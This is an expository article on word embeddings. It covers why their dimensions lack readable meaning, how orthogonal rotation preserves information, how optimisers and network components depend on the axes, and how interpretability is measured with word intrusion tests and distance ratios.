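# Rotating and sparsifying word embeddings to make their dimensions interpretable

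## What is a word embedding, and why do its dimensions usually lack a readable meaning?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents one word. Language software uses embeddings because spelling is a poor guide to meaning. Nothing in the letters of "france" puts it closer to "germany" than to "chairman", but a useful embedding gives the two countries similar numbers. A program derives these numbers from a large body of text. It relies on the distributional hypothesis, published by the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954, that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

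The word vectors form a table, the embedding matrix W, with one row per word and one column per dimension. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, trained vectors on English Wikipedia and got a matrix with 306,491 rows and 300 columns. Each row is labeled by its word, but the columns have no labels. A "dimension" is one of these columns or, in geometric terms, one coordinate axis of the 300-dimensional space in which the words lie.

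To find out what a dimension stands for, one can sort the vocabulary by value in that dimension and read the top words. Park and colleagues did this for five randomly picked dimensions of their vectors. One had the top words "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic", and another had "mining, footballer, population, laps, settled". It is hard to see a topic in either. The best of the five was "score, two, best, three, four", which is mostly about numbers. Park and colleagues judged only a few of the 300 dimensions to be readable.

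And yet the same vectors work. They answered about 67% of 8,869 semantic analogy questions correctly (man is to woman as king is to what?). Tests of this kind compare whole vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Since the sum runs over all 300 columns, a comparison can be accurate even if no single column means anything. The table therefore contains the information, but it is hard to read from individual columns because of how training produces them.

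### From text to vectors

Most of the vectors in this literature come from word2vec, software that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, or from closely related methods. The best-known variant of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, goes through a text word by word and pairs each word with nearby words. In the sentence "the minister resigned on Monday", with a window of two words to each side, it pairs "resigned" with "the", "minister", "on" and "Monday".

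Every word has two vectors, one for its appearances at the centre of the window (w, a row of W) and one for its appearances as context (c, a row of a second matrix C). For each pair the program computes the dot product x = w·c and converts it to a probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that the pair really came from the text. Then it adjusts both vectors slightly to raise that probability. If this were all, every vector would drift towards every other, so the program also draws k random words, pairs them with "resigned", and adjusts the vectors to lower the probability for those. What it tries to maximise, for one observed pair, is

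log σ(w·c) + k · E[log σ(−w·c_N)]

where c_N is the vector of a randomly drawn word and E is the average over such draws. An adjustment to w amounts to adding a small multiple of c for a real pair, or subtracting a small multiple of c_N for a random one. After training, users normally keep W and discard C.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure is aiming at. Collect all the terms of the objective that involve one particular word and one particular context, set the derivative with respect to x to zero, and the best value of the dot product turns out to be

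w·c = log [P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k

The first term is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two words occur together and how often they would by chance. If a pair occurs eight times as often as chance predicts, its PMI is about 2.08, and with k = 5 the dot product should be about 0.47. The target dot products for all pairs form a table with one row per word and one column per context. Training approximates this table with the product WC', where the prime stands for the transpose (rows and columns swapped).

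The attempt cannot fully succeed with only a few hundred columns. In Levy and Goldberg's runs, on a vocabulary of 189,533 terms with k = 1, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% with 100 dimensions and by 7.4% with 1,000. For a decade it was unclear which compromise word2vec reaches. Karkada, Simon and colleagues solved a close approximation of the problem exactly in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025), for the case where both matrices are the same. The solution keeps the d strongest patterns (eigenvectors) of a table very similar to the PMI table. But rotating its columns in any way gives another solution, and they note that there is "no privileged coordinate basis in embedding space".

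### The objective fixes the product and leaves the columns open

The reason takes one line of algebra. The training objective depends on W and C only through the dot products, that is, through WC'. Take any invertible d × d matrix S, replace W by WS, and replace C by C times the inverse transpose of S. Then

(WS)(C(S⁻¹)')' = W S S⁻¹ C' = WC'

The dot product between each word and each context is unchanged, so the objective has the same value. But the columns of WS are mixtures of the columns of W, in proportions set by S. If the top words of column 17 in one solution are "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic", another equally good solution has quite different top words in column 17.

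Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification*, give a toy example of three words with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Multiplying them by the matrix S, with rows (¾, ½) and (½, ¼), gives (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375). The cosine between the first two words rises from 0 to about 0.99. So the objective determines neither the meaning of the columns nor the similarities between words.

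Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, quantify the mismatch. Their argument covers word2vec and two other standard ways of deriving vectors from co-occurrence counts, GloVe and latent semantic analysis. The matrix S has d² degrees of freedom, which is 90,000 for 300 dimensions. S preserves the cosines between words only if it is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, S'S = I) times a scale factor. Orthogonal matrices account for d(d − 1)/2 = 44,850 of the degrees of freedom, and the scale factor accounts for one more. The remaining 45,149 change the cosines without changing the objective.

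Carrington and colleagues stretched or shrank each column of existing 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, searching for the stretch factors that best matched human similarity ratings. The rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.700 to 0.797 on the WordSim-353 test and from 0.441 to 0.583 on SimLex-999. The search tuned 300 numbers on the test pairs themselves, and Carrington and colleagues warn that anyone who wants usable vectors this way would need cross-validation. Still, the gains show that solutions that score equally well on the training objective can differ a lot in use. They also mean that a value of 2 in one column need not be comparable to a value of 2 in another.

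### What narrows the freedom in practice

An actual training run ends at one matrix, so something must select it.

The starting values of W and C partly determine which solution training reaches. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a conservation law under which W'W − C'C keeps its initial value throughout training if the gradient steps are very small. If that value is zero, training cannot reach solutions in which W has stretched along some direction while C has shrunk to compensate, but the rotation remains undetermined. The argument assumes this special start and idealised steps, so its conclusion is only a rough guide for ordinary word2vec.

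Regularisation, a penalty on large numbers, has the same effect. Mu and colleagues add the sum of all squared entries of W and C to the quantity that training minimises. They prove that, starting from an optimal pair of matrices, changing the columns by S gives another optimal pair if and only if S is orthogonal, because any other S makes the sum of squares larger. The distorted toy vectors above are therefore no longer a solution, but all the rotations still are.

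Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, compute error bars for word vectors by considering the whole range of embeddings that fit a text, weighted by probability. Every embedding is exactly as probable as its mirror image with all signs flipped, so the average vector for every word is zero. They solve this by fixing the context vectors of as many words as there are dimensions, which rules out the mirror image and all other equivalent versions of an embedding. Their results did not depend on which words they fixed. This method makes the columns definite, so a single entry can have an error bar, but it gives no reason to expect the columns to mean something.

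Word2vec's optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, is plain stochastic gradient descent, and each step adds a multiple of one vector to another. If someone rotates all the vectors before training and then feeds in the same pairs in the same order, every step and the final matrix come out rotated in the same way. The orientation of the columns therefore comes from the random numbers at the start. In the simplest case that Karkada and colleagues solved in 2025, where the starting vectors already line up with the patterns to be learned, the strengths of the patterns grow during training while their orientation relative to the columns never changes.

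Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam, an optimiser used to train many neural networks, scales the step in each coordinate separately. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that if two transformers (the type of network behind current language models) differ only by a rotation of their internal axes, they stay equivalent when trained with plain gradient descent but not with Adam. In a small matrix-recovery task in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a rotation that mixes all the axes changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. The change for gradient descent was below one part in 10¹⁵, which is rounding error.

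So the axes make a difference with Adam, but not necessarily a useful one. In the same experiment, Adam recovered the matrix about equally well with and without the rotation (a mean difference of −0.008 ± 0.017 over twelve instances), and when the starting distribution is the same in every direction, no set of axes can be better on average. This result concerns accuracy and does not settle whether Adam moves meanings towards the axes of a large language model, a question that does not arise for word2vec vectors.

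### Why an arbitrary orientation reads as noise

Even if the space contains readable directions, such as one along which countries score high and another for job titles, a randomly oriented axis mixes all of them. With 300 dimensions, each readable direction contributes to a given column with a typical weight of 1/√300, or about 0.06. The column's top words are then those for which many small, unrelated contributions happen to add up, which is roughly how the list "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic" looks.

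Karkada and colleagues (2025) found some support for this supposition. In their models trained on Wikipedia, each of the strongest learned patterns corresponds to a recognisable topic. According to their 2026 paper, however, if the axes are rotated to the directions in which the vectors for the twelve months vary most, the first two coordinates follow the cosine and sine of the time of year, so the months lie on a circle. A circle needs two coordinates, and since both matter equally, no pair of axes within that plane is better than any other. One could label the plane "time of year", but neither axis would mean that alone. Even the best choice of axes would therefore not make every column fully readable on its own.

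Whether unreadable dimensions matter depends on how the embeddings are used. Social scientists who use embeddings to study culture mostly work with distances and cosines, which stay the same when the axes are rotated. Other uses depend on the individual columns. Park and colleagues averaged the word vectors of each sentence and trained classifiers on the averages, for instance to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A linear classifier attaches one weight to each column, so if the columns had names, the weights could help explain its decisions. Named dimensions would also help to explain why word vectors work as well as they do, which is the motive that Park and colleagues stress. Some researchers already interpret individual columns without changing the axes first. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, objects that a meaning found this way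 may vanish when the model is retrained.

The two main remedies are rotation and sparse coding. Rotation multiplies the embedding matrix W by an orthogonal matrix Q, chosen so that the columns of WQ have coherent top words. This preserves the lengths of the word vectors and the angles between them. Sparse coding rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a larger learned set, called a dictionary, so that each word has non-zero values on only a few dimensions.

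## Why does an orthogonal rotation lose no information, and what does it change?

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and four words: italy (3, 3), france (4, 4), minister (3, −3) and chairman (4, −4). The words come from a figure by Park and colleagues, but the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. France and chairman tie for the highest value in the first dimension, so that dimension has no topic. Rotating all four vectors anticlockwise by 45 degrees takes (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

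| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| italy | (3, 3) | (0, 4.24) |
| france | (4, 4) | (0, 5.66) |
| minister | (3, −3) | (4.24, 0) |
| chairman | (4, −4) | (5.66, 0) |

Each word now has a single non-zero coordinate. Job titles have high values in column 1, and countries have them in column 2. But the dot product of italy and france is still 24. It was 3·4 + 3·4 before the rotation and is now 0·0 + 3√2·4√2.

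### The proof

The turn multiplies W by a matrix Q with the rows (1/√2, 1/√2) and (−1/√2, 1/√2). This Q is orthogonal, so Q'Q = I. Since Q is square, Q' is its inverse, and QQ' = I holds as well. For any two word vectors u and v, written as rows,

(uQ)·(vQ) = uQQ'v' = uv' = u·v

Because the rotation preserves dot products, it also preserves lengths, since a vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. The difference between two rotated vectors is uQ − vQ = (u − v)Q, which is as long as u − v, so distances stay the same too. For example, Italy and minister are 6 apart before and after the rotation. Cosines also stay the same, because a cosine is a dot product divided by two lengths. Finally, WQQ' = W, so anyone who has Q can undo the rotation by multiplying by Q'.

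*Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) points out that if the vectors fit the training data without error, one can recover the whole word-context table behind skip-gram from the dot products between word vectors. Rotation preserves these dot products, so rotated vectors work just as well. Shifted vectors don't, because shifting changes the dot products. For example, adding (1, 0) to every word vector changes the dot product of italy and minister from 0 to 7.

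### What other invertible maps keep

Getting W back does not require an orthogonal matrix. If S is any invertible matrix, then WSS⁻¹ = W.

Any invertible linear map also preserves linear separability, the possibility of dividing two groups of words with a flat boundary. A linear classifier gives each word vector w the score wa, where a is a column of weights. With a = (1, 1)', the scores of italy, france, minister and chairman are 6, 8, 0 and 0, so a threshold of 3 picks out the countries. If an invertible matrix S changes each vector to wS, the weights S⁻¹a give every word the same score as before, because wSS⁻¹a = wa.

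The same holds for a neural network. If its first layer multiplies the input w by a matrix A, we can replace A with Q'A and use the rotated vector wQ as input. The layer then computes wQQ'A = wA, so all later layers receive the same numbers as before. In the example, the weights (1, 1)' become Q'a = (0, √2)', and the score of italy is again 3√2·√2 = 6. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) make this observation for invertible matrices in general in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

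Preserving information is a weak requirement, though, because an invertible map S can still change which words are close together. For any 300 words whose 300-dimensional vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), and any 300 independent target vectors, some invertible S maps the first set to the second. Such a map can therefore put italy right next to chairman and far from france. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result about scores for comparing two representations of the same examples. A score that no invertible map changes cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are examples.

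Carrington and colleagues' condition for preserving all angles is that S must be an orthogonal matrix times a scale factor. This follows because the rows of S are the images of the coordinate directions (1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, ...) and so on, which are at right angles, so the rows must be too. The sum and difference of two coordinate directions are also at right angles, and their images stay at right angles only if the two corresponding rows have equal length. A matrix whose rows are mutually perpendicular and equally long is an orthogonal matrix times a scale factor. Zobnin states the condition as orthogonality alone, but a scale factor is also allowed because doubling all vectors, for example, doubles every distance and changes no angle.

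| Change to the vectors | Originals recoverable? | Distances | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal rotation | yes | same | same |
| Rotation and a common scale factor | yes | multiplied by the factor | same |
| Adding one vector to all words | yes | same | change |
| Oblique rotation | yes | change | change |
| Whitening | yes | change | change |

### Oblique rotation and whitening

An orthogonal rotation can put both word groups of the example on axes only because the groups lie at right angles to each other. If the job titles were instead at minister (3, 0) and chairman (4, 0), this would take an oblique rotation, which allows axes at other angles. Its matrix T must satisfy diag(T⁻¹T⁻¹') = I, which means that each row of T⁻¹ has length 1. These rows are the new axes. In this example they would be (1, 0) for job titles and (0.71, 0.71) for countries, so the rows of T would be (1, 0)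 and (−1, 1.41). Minister would stay at (3, 0) and italy would move to (0, 4.24).

The columns are now perfectly clean, but the cosine between italy and minister has dropped from 0.71 to 0. Applying T⁻¹ recovers the old vectors and the relation between them, but ordinary cosines computed on the new coordinates do not show it. For this reason, Park and colleagues' similarity and analogy scores changed under oblique rotation and stayed identical to three digits under orthogonal rotation.

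Whitening distorts angles for another reason. It subtracts the mean vector, rotates the axes until the columns are uncorrelated, and divides each column by its standard deviation. Of these steps, only the rotation preserves cosines. In the original four-word example, the mean is (3.5, 0) and the columns are already uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3.54. Whitening sends italy to (−1, 0.85) and france to (1, 1.13), which changes their cosine from 1 to −0.02. The first column originally varied very little, and only because france and chairman have longer vectors than italy and minister. Dividing each column by its standard deviation makes this small difference as large as the difference between countries and job titles.

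Such a change does harm if the relative sizes of the directions were meaningful. Kornblith and colleagues argue that they are meaningful in neural networks, because networks trained from different random starting values end up with similar large principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most). This is less clear for word2vec, since Carrington and colleagues' stretched columns matched human ratings better. Altering the cosines therefore does not necessarily make them worse, but anyone who alters them has to check whether it did.

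### Which methods give different results on rotated vectors

Replacing A by Q'A repairs a network that somebody has already trained. It is less obvious what happens when one rotates the vectors first and then trains a new model on them. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning method rotationally invariant if training on rotated data and predicting for a rotated example always gives the same answer as working with the originals throughout. (For methods that involve chance, the answers need only have the same probabilities.)

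Ng proves that logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is invariant to rotation. Rotating the weights along with the data changes neither the scores nor the sum of squares, so the best weights for the rotated data are the old best weights, rotated. Ng also lists as invariant the perceptron, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from starting weights with no preferred direction. For the networks, this assumes plain gradient descent.

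The argument fails for an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the country detector has weights (1, 1) before the rotation and (0, 1.41) after it. The sum of squares stays at 2, but the sum of absolute values falls from 2 to 1.41, so a learner with an L1 penalty can get the same detector with a smaller penalty on the rotated vectors.

The difference can be large when only a few columns matter. Ng generated data with up to 1,000 columns, of which one determined the label, and trained on 100 examples. The error stayed low with the L1 penalty but quickly approached 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, with the L2 penalty. He proves that the number of examples needed grows logarithmically with the number of irrelevant columns under L1, but at least linearly in the worst case for any rotationally invariant method. *Noise misleads rotation invariant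 algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains that such a method has the same loss on every rotated version of a problem, including versions that spread the signal over all columns, so it gains nothing when the signal is in a single column. A good rotation of word vectors could therefore reduce the number of training examples a classifier with an L1 penalty needs, even though it adds no information.

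Decision trees depend on the axes even more directly, since each step of a tree compares one column with a threshold. Separating points where x is larger than y from the rest takes many such steps, but only one after the 45-degree turn, because column 1 is then (x − y)/√2. A rotation can also turn a one-step test into one that needs many steps. In *Back To The Roots* (2023), a comparison of methods for anomaly detection, boosted decision trees did no better than chance once the data had three extra columns of noise and a random rotation. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) attributes part of the trees' success to tables in which mixtures of columns misrepresent the information. The columns of a word embedding are already arbitrary mixtures, so rotating them can do less harm to trees. This may be why Park and colleagues' classification scores,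 from support vector machines and random forests (collections of trees), changed by at most one percentage point under orthogonal rotation.

### Coordinate-wise optimisers

Adam is sensitive to the choice of axes because it squares each entry of the gradient to set its step sizes, and the order of squaring and rotating matters. For example, squaring the entries of (3, 3) and then rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0, 12.7), while rotating first and then squaring gives (0, 18). According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, the only rotations and reflections that don't affect Adam are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs.

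Even a small rotation can change what Adam learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points in the plane, where the best boundary is bent. Adam found a bent boundary close to the best one, and gradient descent found a straight one. When they rotated the data by π/32, less than 6 degrees, gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data, but Adam now found a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. They took the data distribution from earlier work that had used it to demonstrate Adam's advantage, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect typically is.

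Results for larger networks are mixed. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the whole parameter space, and that rotations confined to single layers harm training less. Rotating a network's input vectors is equivalent to rotating only its first layer's weights, so the effect on a model trained on rotated word vectors is probably small, but it may not be zero.

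### Non-linear functions and rotated language models

Neural networks apply non-linear functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each coordinate separately. ReLU turns the vector for minister, (3, −3), into (3, 0). After rotation, this vector is (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −3). So the results of applying such a function directly to word vectors depend on the axes.

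In a transformer, the residual stream is the vector that the model carries for each token and updates from layer to layer. It can be rotated by Q without changing the model's output. A matrix sits between the stream and each non-linear function, and multiplying Q' into that matrix cancels the rotation before the function is applied. The matrix that writes the result back to the stream then applies Q again. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, uses this property.

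Normalisation acts on the stream itself, so it can interfere with a rotation. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, so rotating before or after it gives the same result. If RMSNorm has a separate learned scale for each coordinate, that scale has to be merged into the neighbouring matrix first, as *QuaRot* (2024) does. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which depends on the axes. Subtracting the mean from italy (3, 3) leaves (0, 0), but subtracting it from the rotated vector (0, 4.24) leaves (−2.12, 2.12). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this by moving the subtraction into the adjacent matrices and replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

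Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a 200-million-parameter model with a version of RMSNorm. They multiplied a random orthogonal matrix, or its transpose, into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The rotation changed the test loss of about 3.02 by far less than training from a different random initialization would have.

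### Dropping dimensions

Deleting a column can't be undone, and the information lost depends on the axes. In the four-word example, the squared lengths of the vectors add up to 100, and deleting column 1 removes 50 whether or not the vectors have been rotated. Before the rotation, every word loses half of its squared length, while after it, minister and chairman become (0, 0) and the countries lose nothing.

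Rotation is useful for discarding specific information. Park and colleagues suggest removing the dimensions that are irrelevant to a given task, though they did not test this. SliceGPT rotates a transformer's residual stream to its principal components and deletes the ones with the least variance, and only the deletion reduces accuracy.

### Keeping information is not the same as making it readable

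The proof holds for every orthogonal matrix, including one drawn at random. Rotating the four rotated vectors by another 45 degrees gives italy (−3, 3), france (−4, 4), minister (3, 3) and chairman (4, 4). All dot products are unchanged, but france and chairman are again tied for the highest value in column 2.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing at full scale. A few coordinates of their model's stream had extreme values, which raise the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and was far higher in this model. After a random rotation, it was almost exactly 3 and the coordinates no longer had a special role, but the model's predictions were practically the same.

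So preservation is no evidence that a rotation has helped, and not every measure of interpretability would reveal whether it had. Zobnin scales all word vectors to length 1 and scores column k by

Σᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)

which is high if similar words have similar values in the column. He proves that the total over all columns is the same after any orthogonal rotation, and concludes that one can make some columns more interpretable only at the expense of others. But in the four-word example each column scores 4 before the 45-degree turn and 4 after it, although the turn replaced two mixed columns with a column of job titles and a column of countries. The constant total is a property of this formula, and it does not limit how coherent the top words can become.

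## How can one tell whether a dimension is interpretable?

Even a random rotation preserves the distances between word vectors, so one has to judge a rotation by the dimensions it produces. Most papers on the subject print the top words of a few dimensions, but this is a lenient test because authors can choose which dimensions to print, and a reader who expects a list to have a topic can often find one.

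### The word intrusion test

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a stricter test for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic, added a sixth word (the intruder), shuffled the six and asked people which one did not belong. Most people quickly find "apple" among "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". No word stands out in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", so people guess.

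The intruder has a low probability in the tested topic, so it is unlikely to share the topic's theme. It also has a high probability in some other topic; otherwise, people might spot it just because it is rare. Eight paid workers judged each topic, and the topic's score was the fraction who picked the intruder. Guessing would give about 17%.

In one topic, seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, though it was one of the topic's own top words, along with "committee, legislation, proposal, republican". A single stray word can therefore make a topic fail the test even if the rest of it is plainly about politics. Chang and colleagues also found that topic models that better predicted unseen documents often had less readable topics, so one can't infer readability from how well a model fits.

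To use the test on an embedding, one replaces the topic with a dimension and the probability with the word's value in that dimension. Park and colleagues take the top five words and add a random word that is in the lower half of the tested dimension and in the top 10% of at least one other. Their illustration is "daughter, wife, sister, mother, son" with the intruder "bigram". In a dense embedding, the top 10% requirement excludes hardly any words except those with very short vectors. If a word's ranks in 300 dimensions were independent, its chance of missing the top 10% in all 299 others would be 0.9²⁹⁹, or about 2 in 10¹⁴.

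Some versions show only four top words, which raises the success rate of guessing to 20%. *SPINE* (2017) used this version with three annotators on 300 of its 1,000 dimensions. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, gave five people one question for each of the 300 dimensions of a GloVe embedding. These judges found the intruder in 28% of cases, which is not much better than guessing and confirms that the original dimensions are mostly unreadable. For vectors that Şenel and colleagues had trained to follow the categories of a thesaurus, the rate was 71%, but the judges' scores varied widely, from 57% to 81% on the same 300 questions.

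The result also depends on what the judges know. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from their texts because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge, but word embeddings normally include proper nouns. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) describes a dimension whose extreme words are the surnames of famous people called David. This dimension has a clear meaning, but it will fail the test if the judge doesn't recognise the names.

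### The distance ratio

Testing several embeddings with hundreds of dimensions each takes thousands of human judgments. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, therefore replaced the judges with a formula. If a dimension is coherent, its top words should be close together in the embedding and the intruder should be far from them. For the top k words w₁, ..., wₖ of dimension a and an intruder b, let

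D_inter(a) = Σᵢ dist(wᵢ, b) / k

D_intra(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ dist(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (k(k − 1))

The distance ratio of the dimension is D_inter(a) / D_intra(a). Suppose the top words are france, italy and germany, and the distances between them are 3, 4 and 5, so D_intra is 4. If the intruder, chairman, is at distances of 7, 8 and 9 from them, D_inter is 8 and the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as far from the top words as they are from each other.

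To score a whole embedding, Sun and colleagues average the ratios of all dimensions. Park and colleagues instead divide the average D_inter by the average D_intra. If a second dimension has D_inter = 6 and D_intra = 6, the first method gives (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and the second gives 7/5 = 1.4. Park and colleagues also use cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), while Sun and colleagues use Euclidean distance. For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is half the square of the Euclidean distance, so the same contrast produces a larger ratio, with 1.12 becoming about 1.25. For plain skip-gram vectors, Sun and colleagues reported 1.12 and Park and colleagues 1.258, and the choice of distance may explain much of the gap. Scores are therefore best compared only within a paper.

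*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) uses the same ratio and the same rule for choosing intruders. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) also uses the ratio, drawing ten intruders for each axis to reduce the influence of chance.

### The circularity objection

In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining language software, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) object that the distances come from the same vectors as the top words. They argue that replacing people with an algorithm "largely invalidates the test" and that a human or an independent model should have identified the intruder.

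The objection follows partly from how distance is computed. The squared distance between two words is the sum of their squared differences in all columns, including the tested one. The top words all have high values in that column and the intruder has a low one, which pushes the ratio above 1 whatever the words mean.

One can estimate the size of this effect by filling a table as large as Park and colleagues' embedding, with 306,491 rows and 300 columns, with random numbers from a bell curve. The top five values in a column will be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. The expected cosine distance is about 0.94 between two top words and 1.01 between a top word and an intruder, so meaningless columns get a ratio of about 1.08. With only 50 columns, each column accounts for more of the distance and the ratio is nearly 1.5, so scores for embeddings with different numbers of columns are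 not comparable. These baselines are rough, because real word vectors are not independent random numbers, but Park and colleagues' unrotated GloVe vectors scored 1.095, barely above the 1.08 expected from random numbers.

The effect still matters when comparing rotations of the same vectors, even though these have the same number of columns. If the tested column accounts for a share s of the top words' squared length, and these words are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them is about s and the ratio is about 1/(1 − s). A share of 3/8 would give a ratio of 1.6, about what Park and colleagues' best rotation of skip-gram achieved. Rotations chosen to give each word a few large values raise this share directly. Park and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.84 between a dimension's ratio and the average size of its top words' values. They concluded that large values indicate interpretability,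 but one would expect a positive correlation from the arithmetic alone.

Still, a rotation can put most of the length of several word vectors in one column only if the vectors already point in similar directions, and in a trained embedding they usually do because the words appear in similar contexts. A high ratio therefore shows that the axis runs through a tight cluster of words, but not that people would see what these words have in common. The cosines of Park and colleagues' skip-gram vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.374 with human ratings on the SimLex-999 similarity test. Telling an intruder from a coherent group is easier than ranking pairs by similarity, so the formula may do better than this correlation suggests, but only a comparison with human judges can show whether it does.

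### Judges from outside the embedding

Several measures use evidence from outside the embedding. One, common for topic models, averages the pointwise mutual information over all pairs of a dimension's top words, so the dimension scores well if those words often occur together in text. For word2vec, this check is only partly independent of the embedding, because training fits the dot products between word and context vectors to the same statistic.

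*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticises word intrusion because it is expensive and gives only a yes or no for each dimension, though with eight judges, as in Chang and colleagues' version, the answer is graded. It proposes scoring a dimension by comparing its top words with categories that people have compiled. Şenel and colleagues use a version of this score with 110 categories. For example, to test a dimension against ten words of a category, they look at the dimension's top 50 words, and if four of these belong to the category, the score is 40. They repeat this for other numbers of words, both ends of the dimension and all categories, and keep the best result.

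Şenel and colleagues tested two embeddings with both this score and human judges, and the one with the higher score was also more readable to the judges. It scored 65 against 29, and the judges answered correctly 71% of the time against 28%. Two embeddings are a small sample, however, and a score based on categories is bound to favour vectors trained on a thesaurus, even though the two word lists come from different sources. The score also misses any meaning not on the list, such as famous people named David.

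Another of their experiments shows that readable dimensions are easy to get if the vectors don't have to remain useful for other tasks. They replaced the 300 columns with projections of the word vectors onto the vectors of 300 randomly chosen words. The top words in each column tend to be related to the chosen word. The category score rose from 29 to 48, but accuracy on semantic analogies fell from 79% to 3%. An interpretability score is therefore informative only together with a check of what the vectors have lost, and orthogonal rotations lose nothing.

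Musil and Mareček used language models to answer the word intrusion test. They used word2vec vectors with 512 dimensions and a second version with axes chosen by independent component analysis (ICA). A dimension can have a meaning at its positive or its negative end, so they tested both, which gave 1,024 questions for each version. Each question consisted of four words with extreme values at one end of the dimension and an intruder.

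| Judge | Intruders found, original vectors | Intruders found, ICA |
|---|---|---|
| People (mean of three) | 317 | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | 524 |

Guessing would find about 205. Musil and Mareček expect at most one end of each dimension to be readable, so even a perfect set of dimensions would score well below 1,024.

People often see a pattern among five words even when it isn't the one behind the dimension. For the original vectors, all three people found the intruder in 90 questions, but they all chose the same wrong word in 120. For the ICA version, the numbers were 190 and 82. Guessing would produce about 8 unanimous right answers and 33 unanimous wrong ones. (Musil and Mareček's table gives 8 for both, but people can agree on any of four wrong words.)

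GPT-3.5 tended to pick words in certain positions of the list, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, with the intruder in each position once, and counted it as solved if at least three answers were right. This lowers the chance level to 5.8% of questions, or about 59, for a judge who guesses afresh each time, but a judge with an arbitrary, fixed preference for one of the words still passes 20%. The totals for people and for GPT-3.5 are therefore not strictly comparable. The questions also differed, because people saw the four most extreme words and GPT-3.5 saw four drawn at random from the top 20.

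In the experiment, people and both language models rank the two versions in the same order. They may still disagree about particular dimensions, because similar totals can come from different questions. Musil and Mareček say more work is needed to find out which prompts and models make the automated test reliable. Both of their models are also several generations old, so we can't tell from the totals how well a current model would match human judges.

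Madsen and colleagues require a judge other than the embedding's own distances, and a language model meets that requirement. But the model was also trained on text, so it may treat words as related for the same reasons as the embedding, including reasons that people would not notice. Comparing its answers with human answers to at least a sample of the same questions would reveal this.

### Zobnin's conservation result

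Zobnin's measure, Σᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) for column k, needs no judges and no top words. To see why rotation leaves its total unchanged, write the dot product as a sum over columns l:

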